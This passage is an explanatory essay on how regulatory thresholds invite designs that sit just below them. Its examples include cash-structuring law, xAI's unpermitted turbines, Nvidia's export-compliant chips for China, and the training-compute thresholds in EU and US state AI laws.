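The Supreme Court declined to hear Ford's appeal in June 2020, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Ford Motor Co. v. United States*. In March 2024 Ford agreed to settle for $365 million. The Justice Department's *Ford Motor Company Agrees to Pay $365M* alleges a scheme in which Ford misclassified hundreds of thousands of vans between April 2009 and March 2013 and understated their value. About $183.5 million replaced lost duties and the rest was penalties, according to Trade Law Daily's *Ford to Pay 365M to Settle Customs Violations Charges on Cargo Vans* (2024). Ford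 admitted no liability and told Reuters, in *Ford to pay $365m in US import tariff evasion case* (2024), that it strongly disagreed with much of the government's account. The trade court had found that the seats were not a disguise, and the settlement ended the dispute without an appeal court considering that question.

### Laws against avoidance

In Ford's case, the question of purpose arose from the wording of one tariff line. Some laws address purpose in a separate clause aimed at people who arrange their affairs around a threshold.

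American banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000. Section 5324 of title 31 of the US Code makes it a crime to break up a transaction in order to evade that report. A shopkeeper with $18,000 in the safe who deposits $9,000 on Monday and $9,000 on Tuesday to avoid the report commits the offence, even if he earned the money honestly and has paid his taxes. Another shopkeeper who makes the same two deposits because that is what the shop took each day commits no offence.

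Under section 801.90 of the regulations for the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act, the American merger notification law, the authorities disregard any transaction or device that the parties use to avoid notification, and apply the Act to the substance of the deal. Suppose the limit is $50 million and a buyer pays $45 million for a company, plus $10 million to its owner for consulting work that nobody expects him to do. The authorities can treat this as a $55 million purchase, and the parties face daily fines if they fail to report it. But a price of $49 million that both sides honestly agreed on is not a device, which may be one reason deals still cluster just below the limit.

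The European Union's Digital Markets Act places extra duties on very large online platforms, which it calls gatekeepers. One of its numerical tests is whether a service has at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 13 forbids a company to divide its services by contractual, technical or any other means to get around these thresholds. The European Commission can still designate a company that does this as a gatekeeper. A firm that tried to avoid the user threshold by splitting a messaging service with 60 million users into two apps with 30 million each would break the law and could still face the extra duties.

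The main objection to such clauses is that they bring back the uncertainty that thresholds were supposed to remove. In *Merritt* the Supreme Court called uncertainty "the bane of commerce" and wanted customs officers to have as little discretion as possible. An officer can count seats quickly, but he needs contracts and engineering records to learn why they are there. A company may also have had several reasons. Ford planned to discard the seats, yet it also designed them to meet American safety standards. The Court of International Trade thought that weighing one intention against another showed "the folly of the endeavor". The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, and the National Association of Manufacturers complained that the 2019 ruling left importers unsure what duty they would owe.

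Ford's history supports the complaint. A federal court found its practice lawful in 2017, but in 2024 the company agreed to pay more than $181 million in penalties for it. Importers can ask Customs for a ruling in advance, and the settlement requires Ford to do so for certain new imports over five years. Customs can later revoke such a ruling, as it did with Heartland's.

The reply to this objection is that the uncertainty falls mostly on arrangements that would make no sense without the rule. A carmaker that installs seats for passengers to use has little to fear from an official who asks why they are there. Purpose can also be easier to prove than the objection implies, at least in a large company. Ford could not scrap the rear seats of thousands of vans without a contract, a code to identify the vans and instructions to the workers. The shopkeeper doesn't need to tell anyone his purpose,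 so prosecutors may have only the pattern of his deposits as evidence.

A purpose test would have been much less useful against the Outback, because Subaru had both regulatory and commercial reasons to raise the car, and its buyers kept the extra height. Such tests work best against a step that someone soon reverses, or that has no value apart from its legal effect. A regulator can often avoid judging the motive for a temporary arrangement by limiting how long it may last.

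### Turbines on trailers

Elon Musk's AI company xAI, now part of SpaceX, has used gas turbines to power its data centres around Memphis, Tennessee. Under the Clean Air Act, a stationary source of pollution that large generally needs a permit before construction. A different part of the Act covers nonroad engines, a class meant for movable machinery, and regulates them mainly through standards for their manufacturers.

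xAI ran as many as 35 turbines at its first Memphis site. Jacobs reports in *EPA shuts down xAI's off-grid turbine loophole at Colossus data center* that the company relied on the nonroad label and on a local rule that let generators run for up to 364 days without a permit. Local health officials supported its position, according to E&E News' *EPA pokes Musk over using unpermitted turbines for AI*. IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Tried to Shut Down Pollution Lawsuit* reports that the company later removed 20 turbines and obtained permits for the other 15.

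In a national rule issued in January 2026, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) wrote that it had historically regulated even portable turbines as stationary sources. The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, quoted that passage as a rebuke to xAI's defenders. But the rule also created a category with lighter requirements for temporary turbines because, the agency explains, getting a permit can take longer than the need for the power lasts, for instance after a storm damages the grid (EPA, 2026). Small and medium turbines may now stay at one location for up to 24 months under simpler paperwork and a nitrogen oxide limit that most trailer-mounted models already meet.

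Two provisions, both enforceable from dates alone, make the temporary category harder to misuse. According to an EPA fact sheet (2026), an operator cannot keep temporary status beyond 24 months by swapping one temporary turbine for another. A turbine that overstays also loses the status for its whole period of operation, so the operator is in breach from the first day rather than from month 25.

Jacobs concludes that EPA closed the loophole, but the same rule leaves room for another. It excludes portable turbines that qualify as nonroad engines, although according to Clark Hill's *EPA’s New Turbine Rules Provide Air Permitting Relief for Data Centers* (2026), the exclusion takes effect only if EPA adopts emission standards for them in a later rule. Collins and Boudreau (2026) report in *'Mobile' Sources For On-Site Generation May Be A Risky Bet* that the agency's air chief, Aaron Szabo, confirmed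 in March 2026 that it was considering treating large data-centre generators as mobile sources. If it did, operators would get the lighter class from the regulator without having to argue for it.

The court case concerns a second site, just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, which powers the data centre Colossus 2. In July 2025 Mississippi's regulator told xAI that it needed no air permits because the turbines would be "mobile" and "temporary", each staying on a flatbed trailer. The NAACP sued in April 2026, alleging that the 27 turbines then on site could emit about 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, according to The Vanguard USA's *Judge keeps NAACP suit over xAI Colossus 2 turbines alive*. The site had 69 turbines by October.

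On 19 October Judge Debra Brown refused to let the Justice Department end the suit, which the department had called a threat to national security. On 30 October she rejected xAI's motion to dismiss, ruling that the turbines are not "mobile sources" under Mississippi's plan for meeting federal air standards. She accepted that the regulator had told xAI it was exempt, but held that the regulator's reading did not bind the court, according to TecnoAndroid's *SpaceXAI, la causa NAACP sulle turbine a gas va avanti*. Official reassurance therefore did not protect xAI, just as it had not protected Heartland.

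Brown has not yet decided whether xAI is liable or whether it must switch the turbines off. On 30 November the federal government asked permission to appeal her refusal to dismiss the case (Setty, 2026, *Feds Seek Appeal On Bid To End NAACP's XAI Pollution Suit*). Mississippi allows temporary turbines to run for 12 months but has already given some of xAI's five more because the permanent, permitted plant was late (Mississippi Today, 2026, *Judge denies Trump administration request to dismiss NAACP lawsuit against xAI*). The company says it will remove all 69 turbines by July 2027. The first arrived in August 2025, so even those could leave just within EPA's 24-month limit. Meeting that limit would not answer the NAACP's claim, because EPA's new category still treats temporary turbines as stationary.

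## AI chips designed to fit export limits

Since October 2022, the United States has required a licence to sell the most powerful AI chips to China. Nvidia, which designs most of these chips, then made three versions for Chinese buyers that stayed within the published limits: the A800, the H800 and the H20. Officials twice extended the controls to cover these versions, but in 2026 they created a way for Nvidia to sell China the H200, which is far more powerful than the H20.

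### What the limits measure

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, rates a chip by its total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length

The bit length is the number of binary digits the chip uses for each number. Chips perform more operations per second on shorter numbers, so multiplying by the bit length makes the figures comparable across lengths. The H100, which Nvidia launched in 2022, performs 989.5 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 989.5 × 16 = 15,832. It performs twice as many operations on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is the same.

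BIS also uses performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. The H100 has an area of 814 mm², so its density is 15,832 ÷ 814 = 19.4. The H20 has the same area but performs only 148 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 2,368 and its density is 2.9.

Buyers also care about interconnect bandwidth, which is how fast a chip exchanges data with other chips, and memory bandwidth, which is how fast it reads from its own memory. The table uses Nvidia's specifications.

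| Chip | TPP | Performance density | Interconnect | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 600 GB/s | 2.0 TB/s |
| A800 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 400 GB/s | 2.0 TB/s |
| H100 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 900 GB/s | 3.35 TB/s |
| H800 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 400 GB/s | 3.35 TB/s |
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 900 GB/s | 4.0 TB/s |
| H200 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 900 GB/s | 4.8 TB/s |

### Slower links on the A800 and H800

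The October 2022 rule applied to chips that scored at least 4,800 on an earlier version of TPP and had an interconnect of at least 600 gigabytes per second. The A100, then Nvidia's main AI chip, scored 4,992 and had an interconnect of exactly 600 gigabytes per second, so BIS probably set the limits to cover it.

The rule covered only chips that met thresholds for both processing performance and interconnect speed, so Nvidia could avoid it by lowering either one. It kept the processing performance the same and cut the interconnect speed to 400 GB/s, turning the A100 into the A800 and, a few months later, the H100 into the H800. The H800 had more than three times the processing performance at which the controls began, but Nvidia could still sell it to China without a licence.

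A slower interconnect hampers the training of large models, which runs on thousands of chips that constantly exchange results. Chen Jing, a Chinese technology analyst quoted in Global Times' *US pressure on Nvidia exposes bid to curb China's tech progress*, says that training needs efficient interconnects as well as raw computing power. But engineers can reduce the traffic between chips. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported training its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s. It avoided one common way of splitting a model's layers across chips because the H800's links were too slow for it, and it set aside 20 of each chip's 132 processing units, about 15%, to move data. Despite these constraints, V3 competed with leading American models.

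The best public evidence about what a Chinese developer could do with a redesigned chip is DeepSeek's own account. American officials have alleged that DeepSeek also had access to restricted H100s, while Nvidia said its review found that the company had used lawfully acquired H800s. Smuggling makes it harder to establish which chips Chinese models in general used. According to Tom's Hardware's *Jensen Huang says he didn’t know Alice Huang was a spy* (2026), restricted Nvidia chips remain readily available in China at inflated prices. A good Chinese model is therefore weak evidence about any particular chip unless its developer says which chips it ran on.

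### The 2023 rewrite and the H20

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rewrote the limits in October 2023. In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), the agency explained that it had learned of chips outside the 2022 limits with "nearly comparable AI model training capability". It added a performance density test and dropped the interconnect test, so chipmakers could no longer avoid the limits by slowing a chip's interconnect.

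| TPP | Performance density | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any | Strict controls |
| 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | Strict controls |
| 2,400 to just under 4,800 | 1.6 to just under 5.92 | Lighter controls |
| 1,600 to just under 4,800 | 3.2 to just under 5.92 | Lighter controls |

Under the lighter controls, a seller could notify BIS of a shipment to China and go ahead if the government raised no objection within 25 days.

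The density test was meant to stop buyers from replacing one restricted chip with several smaller ones. If a maker cut the H100 design into four equal chips, each would have a TPP of 3,958, which is below 4,800, but its density would still be 19.4, so the strict controls would apply. Cutting the design into ten would lower each chip's TPP to 1,583, below the lowest limit in the table. BIS presumably judged that linking so many small chips would be too expensive or too slow to be worth controlling.

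Nvidia's next chip for China was the H20. Its TPP of 2,368 is 1.3% below the 2,400 limit, and its density of 2.9 is below 3.2, so not even the lighter controls applied. The H20 uses the same large piece of silicon as the H100 with much of the processing disabled, but the disabled part still counts towards the area, which lowers the density. The density test was aimed at small, dense chips, and at the same TPP any chip smaller than 740 mm² would have reached 3.2 and needed a notification.

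Nvidia reduced only the specifications that BIS used to set its export limits. After BIS dropped the interconnect test, Nvidia restored the link speed to 900 gigabytes per second in the H20, the same as in the H100. Neither the 2022 nor the 2023 limits covered memory bandwidth, which is higher in the H20 than in the H100.

The 2023 rule set a separate limit for gaming chips, exempting chips with a TPP below 4,800 if their makers did not design or market them for data centres. Nvidia's RTX 4090 gaming card had a TPP of about 5,300. Nvidia released the 4090 D for China, with 11% fewer processing cores and a TPP of about 4,700.

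### Why a slow chip can run a model quickly

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, the chip reads the model's parameters (the numbers set in training) from memory and performs roughly two operations with each. If a model has 70 billion 8-bit parameters, or 70 gigabytes, the H20 takes 17.5 milliseconds to read them but only half a millisecond to do the arithmetic, so its processors are idle nearly all the time. The H100 does the arithmetic about seven times faster but takes 20.9 milliseconds to read the parameters. With one user, the H20 is therefore almost a fifth faster than the H100, although it has only 15% of the H100's TPP.

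Operators usually serve many users at once, because reading the parameters once can then produce a token for each user. Adding users increases the arithmetic but not the reading. The table assumes that each round of tokens takes as long as the reading or the arithmetic, whichever is slower.

| Users served at once | H20, time per round | H100, time per round |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.5 ms | 20.9 ms |
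| 44 | 20.8 ms | 20.9 ms |
| 100 | 47.3 ms | 20.9 ms |
| 295 | 139.5 ms | 20.9 ms |

The H20 keeps its lead up to 44 users. At 295 users, the H100 produces 6.7 times as many tokens per second as the H20, which is the ratio of their TPPs. Training is like the last row of the table because the chip processes thousands of tokens together, so the H20 is poor at it. The table leaves out the data stored for each conversation (the key-value cache), which the chip must also read from memory for every token. Long conversations therefore favour the H20 more than the table shows.

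Total processing performance (TPP) is a reasonable proxy for how useful a chip is in training, but a much worse one for how well it runs a finished model. This difference became more important after the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had set the limits. From late 2024, developers released models that write thousands of tokens of reasoning before they answer, so running models took up more of the industry's computing. Nvidia chose the H20's memory, but some of the chip's later value came from this shift toward running models.

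### Compliance or circumvention

Nvidia said in November 2022 that the A800 met the government's clear test for export and that customers could not program it to exceed the limit. That was true, and telling makers in advance what they may sell is one of the main reasons to publish a numerical limit. BIS had chosen not to restrict weaker chips because it wanted the controls "as focused as possible". The limits also made training harder for Chinese buyers, who would have needed nearly seven times as many H20s as H100s to train a model.

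Gina Raimondo, then Commerce Secretary, rejected this reasoning in December 2023. She warned that if a company redesigned a chip around a cut-off and it still enabled China to do AI, she would restrict its export the very next day. The department did not restrict the H20 until April 2025.

BIS's own finding supports her on the A800 and H800. The agency had set out to limit AI training, but it found that chips it did not control could train models almost as well as those it did. The H20 is a closer case because BIS described its purpose in two ways in the 2023 document. In the passage that sets the new limits, it aims to control chips for AI training, which the H20 does badly. But when BIS describes the danger, it refers to both developing and deploying AI models for China's military, and deploying models means running them. The H20 was consistent with the narrower purpose but undercut the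 broader one. Nvidia is not much to blame for that, since BIS wrote both passages and chose a measure that served only the narrower purpose.

In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell China the H20, or any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two. It notified the company directly, without first changing the published limits. This power makes it riskier to design chips to fall just within the limits, because a chip can meet every published limit and still suddenly lose its market. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for H20 stock and orders it could no longer use. In July the government reversed itself and said it would grant licences.

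### The terms for the H200

On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China in exchange for a 25% fee to the government, according to JD Supra. The H200 has the same processing performance as the H100 and faster memory. *Regulations and implications of selling NVIDIA’s H200 chips to China*, a forum post, calls the H200 six times as powerful as the H20, which is roughly the ratio of their total processing performance. The H200's memory bandwidth is only 20% higher than the H20's, so the improvement is much smaller for a customer who mainly runs models for a few users at a time.

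The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) then issued the rule in *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). It covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Exporters still need a licence for these chips, but BIS now considers each application on its merits instead of presuming that it will refuse. The H200 is well within both limits. A rival chip from AMD, the MI325X, has a TPP of 20,800, according to Introl's *BIS Reverses Course*, which is 1% below the limit. BIS fitted the limit to this chip, which AMD was already selling and which the rule names, although the result would look like bunching on a chart.

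Several conditions make it hard to design another chip for China like the H20. The new policy covers only chips that were already on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule, and applicants must explain any change to a model's specifications since its launch. The total processing performance of a model's exports to China may not exceed half the total its maker has shipped to American customers. If American customers have received 800,000 chips, the maker may export up to 400,000 of the same chip to China, so a version made only for China would have a quota of zero. An independent American laboratory must also test a sample from every shipment, whereas carmakers rate their own trucks for towing.

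Nvidia's customers commented on a draft of these conditions. The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government feedback* (2026) reports a congressional committee's summary of testimony by Tim Teter, Nvidia's top lawyer. According to the summary, the Commerce Department shared its proposed terms with Nvidia in early 2026. Nvidia then collected edits from Alibaba, ByteDance and perhaps others, and Teter told American agencies the Chinese companies' position. It is unclear whether the department adopted any of the changes.

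Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, defended the policy in a statement quoted in ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. He said that controls "should evolve with changes in technology" and that selling the H200 under conditions would strengthen the American technology ecosystem. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, argues that a complete ban would push China to build up its own chip industry, as The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026) reports. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, replies that China will build that industry anyway, and that selling chips to China helps it during the years this takes. Nvidia would profit from the sales, and Anthropic competes with the Chinese developers who would use the chips.

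Later events partly support Amodei, because Beijing was less eager for American chips than Huang's argument requires. Washington approved nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, but H200 deliveries were still negligible in mid-July, according to Li (2026), in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*. China had restricted imports to reduce its dependence on American technology. By November, about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong pending permission to enter the mainland, and several large internet companies had received only about 10,000 each, according to Reuters reporting in Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*. Huang could answer that years of American controls drove Beijing to this policy.

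On 17 November Nvidia announced that it had stopped shipping the H200 and related chips to China, after selling $2.4 billion of them there in the previous quarter, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. The company gave no reason. Huang had resigned five days earlier during a scandal that also prompted Congress to investigate how restricted chips reached China, and the board reinstated him later that month. On 1 December he told lawmakers that chip sales needed national security boundaries, but that within them America was stronger when its companies competed.

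### Renting the chips instead

A Chinese company can use chips without importing them by renting time on them in, say, a Malaysian data centre. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS used to advise that export rules did not apply to such a service, because the provider ships nothing to the customer. The limits on TPP and density applied to the export of a chip, so a customer could avoid them by using the chip remotely.

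BIS changed this in November 2026, with a rule that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the centre will give a Chinese-headquartered company access to more than 12 million TPP in total. Each H200 has a TPP of 15,832, so 758 of them exceed the threshold. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the rule also covers chips already installed abroad if their operator later starts providing such access, and it adds together the capacity of data centres that share computing resources or workloads.

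Chips in separate data centres count toward the same total only if they share a workload. A company that rented 700 H200s in each of three centres would have about 11 million TPP in each and 33 million overall. If it trained one large model across all three, the centres would be sharing a workload and the company would exceed the threshold. To run a finished model, however, it could put a copy in each centre to serve separate users. Unless BIS treats those copies as a shared workload, the new threshold restricts training more tightly than running models, as the limits on the H20 did.

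According to Asianet Newsable's *US Tightens Restrictions On Remote Access To Advanced AI Computing Power*, the rule also exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos to show a user, if the operator files reports and the system cannot generate new content. An operator can switch the same chips between recommending and generating content by loading different software.

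## Training-compute thresholds and what they leave out

Laws in the European Union, California, New York and Illinois apply to AI models based on how much arithmetic a developer does to train them. This is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), such as a single multiplication. In the EU, a developer has extra duties for a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP (a 1 followed by 25 zeros), and the three American states set the threshold ten times higher. When legislators drafted the EU's AI Act, one stage of training accounted for 90% to 99% of the total, according to a 2025 analysis by writers from Epoch AI, a research institute, and Google DeepMind. Developers have since started relying on other methods, some of which make a model much more capable while adding little or nothing to the total that the laws count.

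### The lines in force

The European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* use a threshold of 10^23 FLOP of training compute to decide whether a model is general-purpose. The threshold applies to models that can, for example, generate language or turn text into images. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk. Its provider must then notify the Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and secure the model and its hardware. The Act's chapter on general-purpose models has applied since 2 August 2025.

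The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the compute threshold or of expecting it to do so, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. That can be before training ends. The provider may also argue that its model lacks high-impact capabilities despite meeting the threshold, as Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* explains, and the Commission may revise the threshold as technology changes.

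California's SB 53, in effect since 1 January 2026, covers foundation models, which are trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Anyone who trains such a model with more than 10^26 operations is a "frontier developer" and must report critical safety incidents and publish a short report when releasing the model, covering matters such as its intended uses. A frontier developer whose group had revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year is a "large frontier developer" and must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and summarise its risk assessments in each release report.

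New York and Illinois have adopted the same two thresholds. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and a heavily amended version in March 2026 (Wiley, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Illinois followed with SB 315, which adds a yearly independent audit (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

| Law | Compute line | Revenue line for the heavier duties | Start |
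|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | None | August 2025 |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 | $500 million | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 | $500 million | January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | 10^26 | $500 million | Disclosure statement January 2027, framework and audits January 2028 |

Because the revenue test counts affiliates, a company can't escape it by splitting into small subsidiaries. But the test misses a new laboratory that uses investors' money to train its first model. That laboratory would have to file the short report and the incident reports, but it wouldn't need a risk framework or, in Illinois, an audit.

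Congress may replace the state laws. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill dated 22 July, would override all three on transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, according to the forum post *Congress moves at tech pace*. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains that another federal draft, the Great American AI Act, closely follows the state laws but also sets a revenue threshold for ordinary frontier developers. The new laboratory might therefore have no obligations under that draft.

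### Estimating the count

A developer can estimate training compute before it starts, using a simple formula:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction, the same as in a finished model, and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters.

| Model | Parameters used per token | Training tokens | Estimated compute |
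|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 |

The training compute for DeepSeek-V3, the Chinese model trained on H800 chips, was a third of the EU threshold and about 3% of the American one. The compute for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was nearly four times the EU threshold but well below the American one.

DeepSeek-V3 scores so low partly because of its design, known as a mixture of experts. It has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for any one token. The smaller number is the right one to put into the formula, because only the parameters in use take part in the computation. Using all 671 billion would give 6.0 × 10^25, which is above the EU threshold. Two models with the same total number of parameters can therefore fall on opposite sides of the threshold.

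The other method multiplies the speed of the chips by the time they run. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, calculate that one Nvidia A100 running at full speed for a week performs 1.9 × 10^20 operations, so reaching 10^25 in a week would take about 53,000 of them. In real training runs, chips operate well below full speed. At 40% of full speed, 10,000 H100s would need 29 days to reach 10^25 and 292 days to reach 10^26. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, the two runs would cost about $14 million and $140 million.

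Heim and Koessler point out that there is no standard way to measure training compute, but doubt that the details matter while it grows about fourfold a year. At that pace the largest runs grow by 30% in under three months, so a 30% error rarely changes whether a frontier model is above or below a threshold. But the choice of method matters a great deal to a developer whose run comes to 1.1 × 10^25 by one method and 0.9 × 10^25 by another. A provider that notifies the Commission must explain its method, but one that settles on the lower figure doesn't have to notify the Commission.

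### What goes into the total

The AI Act's Recital 111, which Heim and Koessler quote, counts the computation used for every method meant to make a model more capable before its developer deploys it. Its examples are pre-training, fine-tuning and generating synthetic data. The Commission's guidelines include an annex on the subject (European Commission, 2025). The state laws use a narrower definition. The New York State Senate's amended bill (2026) covers the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications", and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* repeats this almost word for word.

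| Computation | What it does | EU, Recital 111 | State laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Teaches the model to predict the next token of a huge body of text | Counted | Counted |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Trains the model further, on chosen examples or by rewarding good answers | Counted | Counted |
| Synthetic data | Runs a model to write training text | Counted | Not mentioned |
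| Reward models | Trains and runs separate models that score answers | Not named | Not mentioned |
| Teacher's training | Trains a larger model for a smaller one to learn from | Not named | Not mentioned |
| Use | Runs the finished model for its users | Not counted | Not counted |

Because later training counts toward the threshold, a developer can't stay under it by dividing one run into several. Suppose a developer trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations, releases it, and then improves it in three rounds of reinforcement learning that take 0.5 × 10^25 each. No single stage exceeds 10^26, but the total after the third round is 1.05 × 10^26, so the improved model is a frontier model. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) warns developers that they can cross the threshold this way.

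Generating synthetic data can take a noticeable share of the compute. Epoch AI's analysis puts it at about 25% of the pre-training compute budget for Microsoft's phi-4, an extreme case because a stronger model wrote much of phi-4's training text. If a developer spends 9 × 10^24 operations on training and another quarter of that on writing the data, the total of 1.1 × 10^25 is over the EU line. If both figures were ten times larger, the model would pass the American line only if writing the data counted as part of "the original training run", which the state laws don't specify.

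Reward models are even harder to fit into compute thresholds. A developer may generate millions of answers to train a model that only judges other answers. OpenAI researchers credited such models, together with a "universal verifier", for their gold-medal score at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Epoch describes this computation as not counted under current rules. That seems right for the state laws, but the recital's general wording looks broad enough to cover it, since reward models are built only to enhance other models.

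### When another company modifies the model

Many companies start from a model that someone else has trained. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that changes a model significantly becomes the provider of a new one. The Commission judges case by case whether a change is significant. It generally presumes so if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). Paul Weiss' *EU Commission publishes guidelines on general purpose AI obligations* describes the guidelines as non-binding.

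A third of Llama 3.1 405B's training compute is about 1.3 × 10^25 operations. A company could therefore modify the model with 1.2 × 10^25 operations without triggering the presumption, although a model trained from scratch with that much compute would exceed the EU threshold. The limit is lower when the modifier can't find out how much compute the original took. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* gives it as a third of 10^25 operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for others. A company modifying Llama could then use only about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, so it benefits when the original developer publishes the training compute.

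A company might also try to avoid the one-third rule by splitting a modification into steps. Two affiliates could each add 30% in turn, for a total of 60%, without either exceeding a third. The case-by-case test lets the Commission treat the two steps as one.

The state laws contain no such fraction, and it is unclear what they require of a company that modifies an existing model. A model's compute total includes its original training, so a lightly fine-tuned copy of a model above the 10^26 threshold is also above it. But California and New York define a frontier developer as someone who "has used, or intends to use" that much computing power, which suggests that a company adding only a little is not a frontier developer. Cooley advises companies that fine-tune or retrain frontier models to check whether the law applies to them.

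### Distillation and the clause New York dropped

In distillation, a developer trains a small "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher". According to the Epoch analysis, an early student model called DistilBERT kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 40% fewer parameters and 3% of the training compute. Developers distil mainly because small models are faster and cheaper to run. Meta, for instance, trained its small and mid-sized Llama 4 models from a larger one named Behemoth.

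Suppose a developer trains a teacher model with 500 billion parameters on 40 trillion tokens. It then trains a student model with 50 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens, and runs the teacher on all of those tokens so that the student can copy its predictions. Running the teacher without updating it takes two operations per parameter per token, instead of the six that training takes.

| What the count for the student includes | Total | Over the EU line? | Over the American line? |
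|---|---|---|---|
| The student's own training | 0.6 × 10^25 | No | No |
| Also the teacher's predictions | 2.6 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
| Also the teacher's training | 14.6 × 10^25 | Yes | Yes |

The student could be subject to every law in force or none, depending on a choice that doesn't affect what it can do. The first row is the most natural reading of the state laws' wording, since a student has its own parameters and isn't easily described as a modification of its teacher. On that reading, distillation starts a new compute count rather than adding to an existing one, as further training does.

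New York's legislature anticipated this. The version of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) that first passed had a second definition of a frontier model, which covered any model distilled from a frontier model if the computing for the new model cost more than $5 million. At $2 per chip-hour and 40% of full speed, the computing for the student in the example would cost about $8.4 million, so the clause would have covered it.

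The March 2026 amendment removed the clause by repealing the whole article and replacing it with California's definition, which does not mention distillation. Cooley lists the removal among the changes that brought New York's law into line with California's.

The lost clause also had weaknesses. It defined distillation as training a smaller model with "similar or equivalent capabilities", so a developer could have argued that its smaller model was too weak to qualify. The duties also applied only to companies that had spent over $100 million on computing for frontier models. A newcomer that spent $8 million distilling someone else's model would have been exempt, however capable the resulting model was.

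The amendment also removed a cost test that would have exempted models as computing got cheaper, even if the models themselves did not change. The first version covered a model trained with more than 10^26 operations only if the computing had cost over $100 million. On the same assumptions about speed, a 10^26 run costs less than that once the rent per chip-hour drops below about $1.42.

A developer benefits most from the remaining gap by keeping its teacher model private. The state laws require a transparency report when a developer deploys a frontier model, which means making it available to others. A developer that uses the teacher only internally and sells the student deploys no frontier model, so it doesn't need a transparency report for either. Large developers must still have a risk framework for the teacher and send the state regular summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risks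 from its internal use.

### Small amounts of training with large effects

The laws do count reinforcement learning, but they give each operation the same weight, even though some operations now improve a model far more than others. OpenAI's o1-high, a model trained to reason at length before answering, scored 77% on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions. GPT-4o, the model it probably came from, scored 48%. On the hardest level of a mathematics benchmark, the score rose from 50% to 95%. Epoch estimates that the extra training took less than 10% of GPT-4o's pre-training compute, and that using the same amount for more pre-training would have changed the scores very little. Epoch cautions that OpenAI has not published the compute figures or confirmed which model o1 was based on. Part of the gain came from letting the model think for longer, which isn't training.

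DeepSeek's R1-Zero is a second example. Reinforcement learning raised its score on a 2024 mathematics competition from 10% to 71%, using about a fifth of the compute that had gone into pre-training its base model. If that base is the DeepSeek-V3 of the earlier estimate, the total is still only about 4 × 10^24 operations, well under both thresholds. A fifth is also below the one-third threshold in the EU guidelines, so a separate company that made the same improvement to someone else's model would not be presumed to have changed it significantly.

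A less capable model can take more compute to train than a more capable one. Epoch researchers estimated in 2025 that OpenAI's GPT-5 probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5, an earlier and less capable model, so a threshold set between their estimated compute levels would have covered only GPT-4.5.

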